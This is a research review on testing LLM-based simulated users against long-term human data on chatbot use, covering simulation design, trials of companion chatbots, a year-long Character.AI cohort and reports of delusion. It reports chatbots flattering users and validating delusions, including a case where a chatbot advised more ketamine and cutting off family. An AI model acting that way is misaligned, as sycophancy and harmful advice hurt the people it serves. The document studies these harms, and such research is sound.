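# Testing Simulated-User Predictions Against Long-Term Human Data

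## Simulated users and the long-term claims made from them

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI system. A researcher gives the model a persona, a description of a person that may range from a few demographic facts to a whole life story, and the model writes messages to a chatbot as that person might. Much of this work concerns single tasks or single conversations, but some researchers now use simulated users to study how weeks or months of talking to an AI system affect people, such as whether they grow lonelier or come to hold false beliefs.

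Worry about such effects comes largely from individual cases. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The paper cites almost 300 broadly similar cases documented by a group called the Human Line Project. These cases show that such effects occur, but not how often they occur among all users or whether the same people would have been harmed without a chatbot.

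Answering that takes a cohort, a group of real people whom researchers measure repeatedly. Each round of measurement is called a wave. A cohort study of a year's use takes at least a year, and by then the company may have replaced the chatbot. *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper* (2025) lists similar obstacles across the human sciences, including developmental studies that take years or decades, the cost of paying participants, and experiments that no ethical researcher would run, such as abolishing affirmative action in college admissions to see what follows. In *Long-term Measurements*, a survey of ways to study prolonged chatbot use, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) add that researchers can use simulation to probe harmful conduct by an AI system without exposing anyone to it. Simulation is also cheap. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated seven days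 in the lives of ten people in 71 minutes, at an estimated cost of $6.83.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) recommends cautious use of simulations for exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false alarm. A claim that a product harms its users needs stronger evidence, but according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), researchers have little consensus on what would show that simulated subjects are valid. Some researchers validate a simulation in one setting and then trust it in a related one. A back-test is more direct. Without access to the human data, the simulation predicts results that those data already contain or will soon supply, and the researcher scores the prediction against them.

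### How a multi-session simulation runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know how three months of evening conversations with a companion chatbot affect loneliness. She starts with the persona of a 34-year-old nurse who works nights, has just moved to a new city and finds it hard to start conversations. She gives one language model this description and tells it to write as the nurse would. The chatbot being tested is a second model that sees only the nurse's messages. The two models exchange messages for one session, meaning one uninterrupted conversation.

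A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next except what someone puts into its input, so the researcher's program has to supply the nurse's history each time. The crudest method is to paste the whole transcript into the next prompt. A program can also keep a summary, or a structured record that it edits after each session. Gong and colleagues built a detailed structured record for their simulation of everyday life. The person's background, personality, habits and long-term aspiration stay fixed, while their current goals, plans, interests, needs, relations with others, messages received and known facts can change. The program updates the record when an action succeeds or fails, and later actions start from the updated version.

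Between sessions, the program moves the calendar forward and may simulate events in the nurse's life. In the simplest design, a single sentence in the prompt says that a week has passed. Gong and colleagues divide each day into six slots and let actions have delayed effects, so agreeing to travel next week puts a trip on the calendar. A separate component introduces outside events at random times, such as the announcement of a concert, and each simulated person learns of a change only when it becomes visible to them. Their setup simulates the daily lives of colleagues and friends and doesn't measure a chatbot's influence, but the same method could simulate the weeks between the nurse's sessions.

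After the last session, the researcher measures the outcome she wants to know about, here loneliness. The measure is the instrument she uses, such as an eight-item questionnaire. She can give the simulated nurse the same questionnaire that a human participant would fill in, ask another model to estimate loneliness from the transcripts, or count something in the transcripts, such as mentions of seeing friends. These methods can give different results. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models which score a person's psychology from text are weak approximations unless someone has validated them, and that a user who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. A simulated user also has no actual loneliness to measure, so the questionnaire score is a prediction of how a real nurse would answer.

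A single run also can't show what the chatbot caused. The nurse's score might have risen anyway, since she has just moved. To estimate a treatment effect, which is the difference between having an intervention and not having it, the researcher has to run the same persona again with a different chatbot or none and compare the final scores.

### Simulated time and elapsed time

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate why the gap matters with a user who raises signs of mental distress ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may mean the user is curious about the subject or talking it through, while one mention in each of ten weekly sessions may point to a pattern of much higher risk. The two records hold about the same amount of text, so a model that estimates the passage of time from the volume of text would treat them alike. The survey also cites studies in which language models reason poorly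 about time even when given the exact dates.

The survey borrows a distinction from narrative theory between the space a story takes on the page and the time that passes in the story's world. A novelist can skip ten years by writing "ten years later," and a simulation can skip time just as easily. People in a real cohort live through the weeks that a simulation skips. They sleep, work, quarrel, start a new medication, or have a friend who notices that something is wrong. They also come back wanting different things. Someone who opened a chatbot in January for help with a job application may return in April to talk about a divorce, and the personality and goals in the January persona would no longer describe her well.

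Simulators that also model users' lives outside the chat tend to make events happen too quickly and turn out too well. In preliminary runs of E2Sim, simulated people who acted directly on long-term goals finished months-long research projects in days. They also tended to choose actions that turned out well, even when instructed to consider setbacks, and a separate model that selected among possible actions showed the same preference. To counter this, Gong and colleagues generated several versions of each action, from good outcome to bad, and drew one at random. In a 14-day test, removing the random draw reduced the share of actions that failed to happen as stated from 49% to 19%. A simulated nurse with this bias would join a club, like it and make friends within two weeks, whatever the chatbot did. The bias might cancel out of the treatment effect if it were equally strong with and without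 the chatbot, but nobody has shown that it would.

Checking for consistency does not solve this problem, because a simulated person is easy to keep in character when nothing new happens to them. In another 14-day test, the same team stopped the simulated people from forming new goals. By the second week, 30% of the time slots had no active project, compared with 1% in the full system. Yet the score for how well behaviour followed from a person's history rose from 53.6 to 58.5.

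Most current simulators avoid these difficulties by covering only short periods, typically a few sessions, according to Mitchell and colleagues. They find that when simulations cover longer periods, the number of paths a life could take multiplies and the scenarios become less realistic. They add that a simulated user cannot reveal kinds of harm absent from the model's training data, which is a serious limit for a technology whose long-term effects people have had little time to observe.

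### What existing simulations predict

A claim such as "prolonged chatbot use endangers vulnerable people" can rest on two kinds of evidence from simulations. The simulation may have shown that the AI system behaved badly, for example by agreeing with a delusion or ignoring a hint of suicide, or that the simulated user got worse. Evidence about the system's behavior can be checked without years of follow-up, by using transcripts to see whether real users' messages elicit the same replies. Testing a prediction about users' outcomes requires following a human cohort over time.

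Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) produced a great deal of evidence about conduct in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They collected 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. The language model GPT-5 wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, giving 2,160 scenarios. GPT-5 then wrote the user's messages, following clinical models of how each condition progresses from early signs to crisis. In one scenario, a young child called Mia starts by telling the chatbot about her puppy. Later she calls the chatbot her secret best friend, and by the last stage she is shaking and threatening to smash her iPad because the chatbot has not come back.

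The researchers fed these messages in order to four AI models and had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each reply made harm more or less likely. Of the replies it classified, 37% made harm more likely. On average, 87% of GPT-5's replies improved the situation, compared with 26% for Sao10K Euryale, a community-made role-play model. More than half of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, when the distress was still indirect.

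Mia's decline, however, is scripted. GPT-5 wrote her last message before the tested chatbot had replied to her first, so she declines in the same way whether the replies are superb or terrible. She says that the chatbot remembered her puppy's name "yesterday", but the study did not simulate the passing of a day. The judging model also saw each exchange without the earlier conversation, so the study cannot show how replies build on one another. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write of effects that accumulate over a crisis, but their design measures how systems answer people at successive stages of decline. It is useful for that, subject to their own caveat that human clinicians should check the judging model's ratings, but it does not estimate how many children would decline as Mia does.

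*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who responds to the conversation. Its simulator rests on the theory that a mental disorder is a network of factors that reinforce one another. Anxiety, for example, might lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, which deepens isolation, which in turn increases the anxiety. One model, the Observer, turns a patient's profile into a network of thoughts, emotions, behaviours, bodily sensations and outside triggers, with arrows showing which factors cause or reinforce others. A second model, the Actor, plays the patient according to that network. Parts of the network stay hidden until something in the conversation brings them out. For training, the Actor holds conversations with a simulated therapist, and the Observer reconstructs a network from each transcript. Training then steers the Actor towards the conversations whose reconstructed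 networks best match the original. The profiles come from 516 published psychotherapy cases, which GPT-5 expanded to 3,096.

Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients for fifteen minutes each. They rated them 4.6 out of 5 for authenticity, the highest of four simulators, but 3.9 for staying in role, where the best rival scored 4.5. These ratings are evidence of response realism, which is how closely simulated messages resemble real ones. Li and colleagues then used 42 simulated users to test three commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. These findings also concern the systems' conduct. The interactions were "prolonged" in that the researchers placed a long conversation in the tested model's input beforehand, but they did not span weeks of either simulated or real time.

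The network contains a theory of how people change, and such a theory could predict outcomes. So far the evidence for it is internal, because the training rewards agreement between a conversation and the network that produced it. Li and colleagues write that this agreement does not show that the networks capture what drives real behaviour, and that the simulator still needs validation against longitudinal data on human interactions.

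E2Sim does not predict how people will behave or what will happen to them, although its 60 simulated days make it look the most longitudinal of the simulations. Its ten characters produced 3,600 recorded actions, of which 22% nearly duplicated another, compared with 61% to 74% when a language model wrote the days directly. E2Sim's story was more coherent in that respect, but the simpler methods did as well or better on several consistency scores. Gong and colleagues ran each method once, scored it with a language model, and state that their scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not fidelity to real individuals. Data from a human cohort could not confirm or refute the result, because it is not a claim about real people.

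Chandra and colleagues do make such a claim. They model the user with an equation instead of a language model, which falls outside the usual definition of a simulated user but makes it possible to explain exactly why she goes wrong. The user is unsure about a fact $H$ that is either 0 or 1, such as whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. She starts at even odds, and the truth is $H = 1$. In each round she states an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence, each pointing to the truth with probability 3/5, and reports one. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, assuming that the bot chose impartially and told the truth. But with probability $\pi$ the bot is sycophantic and picks or invents whichever report best supports the opinion she just stated.

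Under these settings every report shifts her odds by the same factor, up or down:

$$\frac{P(H=0)}{P(H=1)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{P(H=0)}{P(H=1)} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{2} \text{ or } \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the simulated user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. That means odds of 99 to 1, which she reaches once reports favouring the falsehood outnumber those favouring the truth by twelve, since $(3/2)^{11} \approx 86$ and $(3/2)^{12} \approx 130$. With an impartial bot, the chance of ever reaching that surplus is $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%. Sycophancy adds a feedback loop, because once she leans towards the falsehood she voices it more often, and the bot then supplies more support for it.

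Across 10,000 simulated conversations at each setting, the rate of spirals was already significantly above the baseline at $\pi = 0.1$, and it rose to one half at $\pi = 1$. A bot that invented reports at random also misled some users, but at every setting it misled fewer than the sycophantic bot did. Restricting the sycophantic bot to true statements lowered the rate but did not eliminate spirals, because the bot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user that the bot might be sycophantic also reduced spirals without eliminating them.

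Chandra and colleagues argue from this ideal reasoner to real people: if someone who makes no errors of inference is vulnerable, it should be no surprise that ordinary users are. The argument's main weakness is that the bot is her only source of evidence for a hundred rounds. A person who reasons far worse may still hear enough from family or the news to avoid being misled. A round also has no fixed length, so a hundred of them could take a weekend or a year. The researchers say they chose the numerical settings arbitrarily because the pattern does not depend much on them, but the overall rate does. The model therefore offers two predictions to test, that more sycophancy leads to more false certainty and that the remedies rank in a certain order. It does not forecast how many users will be deluded by a given date.

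### A division of labour

Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates the behaviour of AI models, would not use simulated users to predict long-term outcomes. In a forum comment from June 2026 or earlier, posted as jsteinhardt, he distinguishes the effect of an AI behaviour on people from a particular system's propensity to show that behaviour. He would estimate the effect from the existing psychological literature, longitudinal studies and expert judgement, and the propensity from simulations. The simulations can be short, because a simulated user only needs to resemble a person closely enough to elicit the same behaviour from the model. He would then use longitudinal studies to check that effect and propensity combine as expected.

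The scheme uses each method for what it does well. Simulations let evaluators compare different models like for like, even if the evaluators have no users to observe. The 18-case study and the safety test in *SimAI* already measure propensity and would fit the scheme without changes. For long timespans, jsteinhardt prefers data from real people and points to an experiment in which economists paid a random subset of Facebook users to stop using the site and then looked at their well-being.

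It is difficult to combine a propensity measured in simulation with harm measured in people. Suppose a human trial finds some harm from a chatbot that flatters in 60% of its replies, and a simulation shows that a new model flatters in 30%. Predicting half the harm would be a guess, because flattery might do nothing below some level, or it might fall mostly on the people whom it hurts most. In the equations of Chandra and colleagues, a bot that invents reports at random and a bot that invents them to please depart from impartiality at the same rate $\pi$, but the second deludes more users because its inventions follow what the user already believes. Propensity alone cannot distinguish the two. The whole long-term conclusion therefore depends on the longitudinal study, which Steinhardt calls a "sanity check". His proposal reduces what the simulation has to get right, but it still requires a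 cohort.

### What a claim must state to be testable

The claim that "sycophantic chatbots make people lonelier over time" is too vague for a cohort study to contradict. If a study finds no change, the claim's defender can say that the participants were the wrong people, used the chatbot too little, or needed another month. A hypothetical version that a study could contradict is that, among adults who live alone and talk to a companion chatbot for at least half an hour a day, those using a sycophantic chatbot will score two points higher on an eight-item loneliness questionnaire after twelve weeks than those using one that disagrees when it has reason to.

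Each part of that sentence removes a way to explain away a failed prediction. The population has to match the personas, so simulated patients derived from psychotherapy cases can represent, at most, people like those in therapy. The amount of use has to be in units found in real people's logs, such as minutes a day or sessions a week, whereas simulations tend to count turns and rounds. The outcome needs a named measure, because a questionnaire score and a count of evenings out may move in opposite directions. The time span has to be in calendar time and short enough for human data to cover. The controlled trials that Mitchell and colleagues list run from three to twelve weeks, so a claim about a year of use would need another kind of data.

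The remaining parts of the claim are its direction and size. Direction alone is an easy test, because a coin flip between "higher" and "lower" would be right about half the time. The prediction also has to get the size right, so a predicted rise of two points fails if the cohort shows a rise of a quarter of a point, even though the direction is correct.

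## Human trials and cohorts that could serve as the test

Four research teams have run randomised trials in which people talked to a chatbot for three or four weeks, and two cohort studies have followed users for about a year. Randomised trials assign chatbots by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference between them estimates a treatment effect. The cohort studies cover more time, but their members chose how much to chat, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

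The longest trials that Mitchell and colleagues list last about four weeks, apart from a twelve-week study by Skjuve and colleagues that doesn't belong on the list because it had no comparison group. Skjuve and colleagues followed 28 people who had just begun using the companion app Replika. Their study can describe how people come to confide in a chatbot, but it can't estimate a treatment effect.

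### Trials of three and four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness (on an eight-item questionnaire scored from 1 to 4), socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

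The differences between conditions were small. After adjusting for time spent, both voice groups ended less lonely than the text group (regression coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03), and people given personal topics ended lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03). Participants who talked for longer each day ended lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But daily time wasn't randomised, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose month was going badly may have chosen to talk for longer.

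Loneliness and socialising both fell a little over the four weeks across all nine conditions. Fang and colleagues can't say whether the chatbot caused either change, because every group used it, and they mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Their trial can therefore test a simulation's prediction that voice leaves people less lonely than text, but not a prediction that using ChatGPT leaves people less lonely than not using it.

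*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) has the control group without a chatbot that such a test needs. The researchers assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly on a 20-item loneliness questionnaire or an 18-item scale of social health, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest effect. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Scoring a simulation only on the last day would therefore not show whether it predicted this temporary difference.

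People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, with a correlation of 0.52. But in the control group, people who more strongly attributed a kind of mind to the word games also reported larger effects, with a correlation of 0.33, so part of the link may reflect how people answer such questions. Among Replika users, seeing the chatbot as humanlike had no significant relation to social health. People's own accounts of how the chatbot affected their social lives are thus a different outcome from their scores on the repeated questionnaire, and a simulation could predict one correctly and the other wrongly.

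In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector to increase or decrease an open model's relationship-seeking behavior. A steering vector is a set of numbers that changes a language model's internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

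In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health, a score that combines loneliness and social connectedness (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10).

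These results can show a simulation to be wrong in several ways. The interval for social health is narrow enough to contradict a simulation in which four weeks with a warm chatbot made people a quarter of a standard deviation lonelier than four weeks with a cold one. The session ratings show how engagement changed over time, so a simulation whose users find the warm chatbot as engaging in session twenty as in session one would be wrong even if it matched the average rating. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and fell at the highest, so an evaluator who followed Steinhardt's proposal and assumed that twice the warmth produced twice the attachment would be wrong about the warmest models.

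Kirk and colleagues also had no group without AI, which makes one of their results hard to interpret. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Either the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good. For a rough answer, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people from a separate study who had talked to the AI once and filled in a survey a month later. The politics group was better off than these people and the emotional group was about the same, which suggests that the political conversations helped. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so the samples may have differed from the start.

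*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the human data that come closest to testing a claim about sycophantic chatbots and loneliness. In the longest of its five studies, 1,364 American adults either had no assigned AI or held twelve conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Participants chose from 16 topics where easy agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so a simulation of the trial would have to clear the chatbot's memory after each one.

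People in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (d = −0.03) and did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by them. A simulation would pass this test if it predicted slightly lower satisfaction and no withdrawal from friends.

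Although this trial has a control group, the main comparisons are with the neutral AI. The controls filled in only the first and last surveys, so they can't be used as a comparison for weekly outcomes. We therefore can't tell from the sycophantic group's lower satisfaction whether a neutral chatbot is better or worse than none. Of the participants assigned an AI, 15.7% did not complete all twelve sessions, while 10% of the controls did not complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout, but their figures (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36) fit a test of three groups, which apparently compared the AI groups with one another and left out the controls.

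### Following users for a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose use of chatbots for company increased tended to become lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Whether chatbot use predicted loneliness therefore depended on the measure. In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, an Association for Psychological Science article on the study, Dunn suggests that turning to AI for companionship may make loneliness worse. However, the analysis was exploratory, and nobody assigned the participants to chat more or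 less.

The other year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a companion platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 362.5 days. It recruited only people who had used the platform for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. Half had used it for more than a year. The cohort therefore excludes people who tried the platform and left within weeks, and it has no newcomers to compare with a simulation that begins at a user's first session.

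Respondents to the first Character.AI survey used chatbots much more than participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Trial participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The typical survey answer fell between "10 to 30 minutes" and "31 to 60 minutes" a day. A trial averaging about five minutes of daily use can't refute a simulation's prediction that an hour a day causes harm.

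Zhang and colleagues measured well-being with six questions, on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They measured intensity of use with seven, including daily time and whether the person would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. With every variable in standard deviations, their estimates for intensity were

$$E_2 = 0.42\,E_1 + \dots$$

$$W_2 = 0.75\,W_1 - 0.03\,E_1 - 0.08\,E_2 + \dots$$

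where $W$ is well-being, $E$ is intensity of use, and the subscripts mark the first and second survey. The dots stand for age, gender, relationship status, time on the platform and a correction for dropout.

The direct association between early use and later well-being is the −0.03 in front of $E_1$. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with no direct link. The indirect association runs through continued use. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive use a year later was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying the two steps gives 0.42 × −0.08, or about −0.03, with an interval from −0.07 to just below zero. This means that someone one standard deviation higher in early use would have later well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through this indirect route. The indirect association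 was −0.02 for self-disclosure to chatbots. For companionship use, it was −0.02 when a language model coded people's descriptions of their use, but a non-significant −0.01 when participants picked their main reason for use from a list.

A second analysis added time spent with other people in person. More intensive chatbot use at follow-up was associated with less in-person time (−0.17), which was in turn associated with lower well-being (0.14 per standard deviation of time). Multiplying the two coefficients again gives about −0.02. The team interprets this as a sign that chatbots displace human company.

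A bad year could produce all of these numbers. For example, someone who loses a partner in month six may feel worse, see fewer people and use a chatbot more by month twelve, without the chatbot use having caused the other changes. The cohort can't rule this out because its second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being together. Only that survey asked about time with other people, so the researchers could not adjust for how sociable each person had been a year earlier. Adjusting for early well-being removes lasting differences between happy and unhappy people, but not the effects of events between the surveys.

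Zhang and colleagues checked whether the timing of the measurement mattered. They replaced chatbot use at follow-up with weighted averages of use in the first and second surveys, and varied the weights. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the first survey was given more weight. That would fit an effect of chatbots that fades within months, but it would also fit people turning to chatbots when they are unhappy. The averages can't distinguish the two explanations because they contain no new information about what anyone did during the year.

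The cohort provides no causal estimate to compare with a simulated treatment effect. For a back-test, the researcher would instead have to simulate a population of light and heavy users, survey them twice and fit the same equations. Even then, the simulation might reproduce the negative link only because its personas of unhappy people described heavy users.

### The people who did not come back

Of the 1,182 people who took the first Character.AI survey, 743 did not take the second. Most of this attrition had no obvious connection with chatbots. About 704 people, or roughly 60% of the original sample, had become inactive on Prolific, the website that recruited them for paid surveys, and the researchers could no longer contact them. Of the roughly 478 people the researchers could still contact, 92% took part again.

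The people who returned still differed from those who did not. In the first survey, they had reported lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use, and they were more often single. Because they were less happy to begin with, comparing the averages from the two surveys can produce a false trend that resembles the decline a pessimistic simulation might predict. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned. Only a comparison of the same 439 people at both times could show how far their satisfaction declined.

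To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. They estimated each person's probability of returning, using the person's baseline answers and the number of tasks they had completed on Prolific. From that probability they calculated the inverse Mills ratio, which is larger for people who were unlikely to return, and added it to the equations for use and well-being. This term is meant to absorb the bias that arises if some unrecorded trait affects both returning and well-being. Its coefficient was close to zero in the well-being equations, so the correction changed little there. However, the method assumes a particular statistical form for the unrecorded traits, and the team acknowledge that it can't eliminate bias from unobserved factors.

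A simple count shows how much the missing people matter. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped. The paper describes them in one place as having stopped using Character.AI and in another as having stopped using chatbots, which are different things for someone who moved to a rival product. Taking the second description, suppose that one simulation predicts that 15% of users will stop within a year and another predicts 60%. The share of the original cohort that stopped is

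$$p = \frac{108 + 743\,q}{1182}$$

where $q$ is the unknown share of the missing people who stopped. If none of them did, $p$ is 108/1,182, or 9%. If all of them did, it is 851/1,182, or 72%. Both simulations fit.

The gap between the bounds is 63 percentage points, equal to the share of the cohort that did not return. It would be just as wide if the returners had all stopped or all continued. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed the study, so the same calculation would leave a gap of 11 points. For a score on a scale, the bounds depend on the lowest and highest possible answers. Average well-being across the whole Character.AI cohort at follow-up could lie between about 2.3 and 6.0 on the seven-point scale.

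Narrower bounds require an assumption about the missing people. If they stopped at the same rate as the returners, the overall rate is 25%. If they stopped at between half and double that rate, the overall rate is between 17% and 40%, which would exclude the predictions of both imagined simulations. The cohort gives some reason to favour the lower end, since intensive users were less likely to return to the survey and more likely to keep using chatbots. But some of the people who left Prolific may have quit Character.AI at the same time. A researcher who wants to use such a range to reject a prediction should state the assumption beforehand, because the survey itself can't support it.

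### Outcomes that both sides can produce

A human study can test a simulation only on quantities that the simulation also produces. The most directly comparable quantities are features of the conversations themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper to the ChatGPT trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 automatic classifiers that use a language model to answer questions about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. They ran the classifiers on over three million ChatGPT conversations and on the 31,857 from the trial. They also tracked usage over three months among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. They published the classifier prompts, so other researchers can apply them to simulated transcripts.

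| Outcome | What human studies record | What a simulation yields | Can the two be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged use | Minutes a day in Fang and colleagues; three months of use in Phang and colleagues | Turns, and sessions if the simulated user decides when to return | Yes, unless the researcher fixed the amount of use |
| Features coded from text | Signs of loneliness, dependence or affection in real conversations | The same features, coded in the same way | Yes, if topics and conversation lengths match |
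| Questionnaire scales | Answers about loneliness, well-being or dependence | Generated answers to the same questions | Only as predictions of human answers |
| Life outside the chat | Time with people in Ibrahim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues | Whatever the program invents between sessions | Weakly |
| Staying or leaving | 108 of 439 returners in Zhang and colleagues had stopped | Nothing, unless the program lets the simulated user quit | Only within the bounds that attrition leaves |
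| Rare clinical harm | Reports from people who say that they or a relative came to harm | Scripted or generated crises | Not as a rate |

Even text coded by classifiers needs careful comparison. In the trial conversations, one positive message was enough to mark the whole conversation as positive, so longer conversations were marked positive more often. A simulated user who writes forty messages where a person writes eight would look more dependent for that reason alone. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier on only a small set of examples and expect occasional mistakes. A classifier may make different mistakes on messages a language model wrote.

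Logged use can be compared between humans and simulated users only if the simulated users can choose how often to use the chatbot. If the researcher schedules one session every evening for three months, daily use can't count as a finding. Dropout is even harder to compare, since a simulated user normally continues until the program stops. Some human behaviour is also meaningful because the person gives something up to do it. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% used their own time to do so, whereas a language model playing a user gives up nothing by saying goodbye.

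A simulated user's questionnaire answers may not measure the same thing as a person's, even though using the same items makes questionnaires look like the easiest outcome to compare. A person's answer to "I feel lonely" depends partly on how they have been feeling, including on evenings that nobody recorded. Psychologists can then check the questionnaire by testing whether its scores agree with other signs of loneliness. A simulated user has had no such evenings, and the language model generates its answers from the persona and the stored history. Mitchell and colleagues argue that psychological scales suit the people for whom researchers developed them, not models whose output only superficially resembles human behaviour.

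A change in the simulated score is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the simulated nurse's loneliness rises from 2.2 to 2.6 over three months of sessions with a companion chatbot. The chatbot's replies may have led the model to portray her as lonelier. But if the model associates long use of companion apps with loneliness, a statement in the prompt that three months have passed might raise the score by itself. Consistent answers to all eight items are not reassuring either, because the model has its earlier answers in context when it generates the later ones. Only real nurses' answers can show whether the score is a good prediction.

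People's answers are also fairly stable over time. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness four weeks later with a coefficient of 0.88, and in the Character.AI cohort the corresponding coefficient for well-being after a year was 0.75. A simulation that receives people's early scores can therefore come close to their later ones by barely changing them, even if it captures nothing about how chatbots affect people.

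### Reports of severe harm

The most alarming harms are too rare for these trials to detect reliably. If one user in 10,000 developed delusions within a month, the expected number of cases in a trial of 2,028 people would be 0.2. Researchers have therefore studied reports from people who come forward. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through a web form between August 2025 and February 2026 to the Human Line Project, a support group that has documented many such cases. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

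Pairs of raters with clinical experience judged that 102 reports described delusional beliefs, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Isolation and broken relationships were common, and four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was twelve months, much longer than a four-week trial.

The 102 reports make up 55% of those submitted through a form about harm. That share doesn't measure how common delusions are among all users, because users who came to no harm had no reason to fill in the form. Suppose one simulation predicts chatbot-related delusions in one user in 100,000 and another predicts them in one in a million. Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million, so the simulations would predict about 9,000 and 900 cases respectively. Even if all 102 reports concerned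 ChatGPT, they would fit the first prediction if one case in 88 was reported and the second if one in nine was. Nobody knows what fraction of cases people report, so the reports can't be used to tell which simulation is more accurate.

The reports can't set a firm minimum either. Some people develop delusions whether or not they use a chatbot, so among hundreds of millions of users, many would do so in any year. Morrin and colleagues could not verify diagnoses, and they present the reports as an early warning that can't establish prevalence or cause. The share of reports that mentioned isolation also differed by 54 percentage points between first-hand and second-hand accounts, perhaps because people with delusions don't recognise them, or because relatives report the more severe cases.

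Researchers can still use the reports to find things a simulation leaves out. The most common theme in the delusional cases, present in 46%, was the belief that the AI was conscious. If no simulated user ever came to believe this, the simulator would be missing something reported in real cases. To test a predicted rate, researchers would have to choose a group of users in advance and follow all of them for a set period, including those who develop no problems.

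## One experiment run on people and on their simulated counterparts

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiment on 530 people and then on a simulated counterpart of each, so every person's judgements are paired with a prediction. None of the trials and cohorts above included simulations of their participants.

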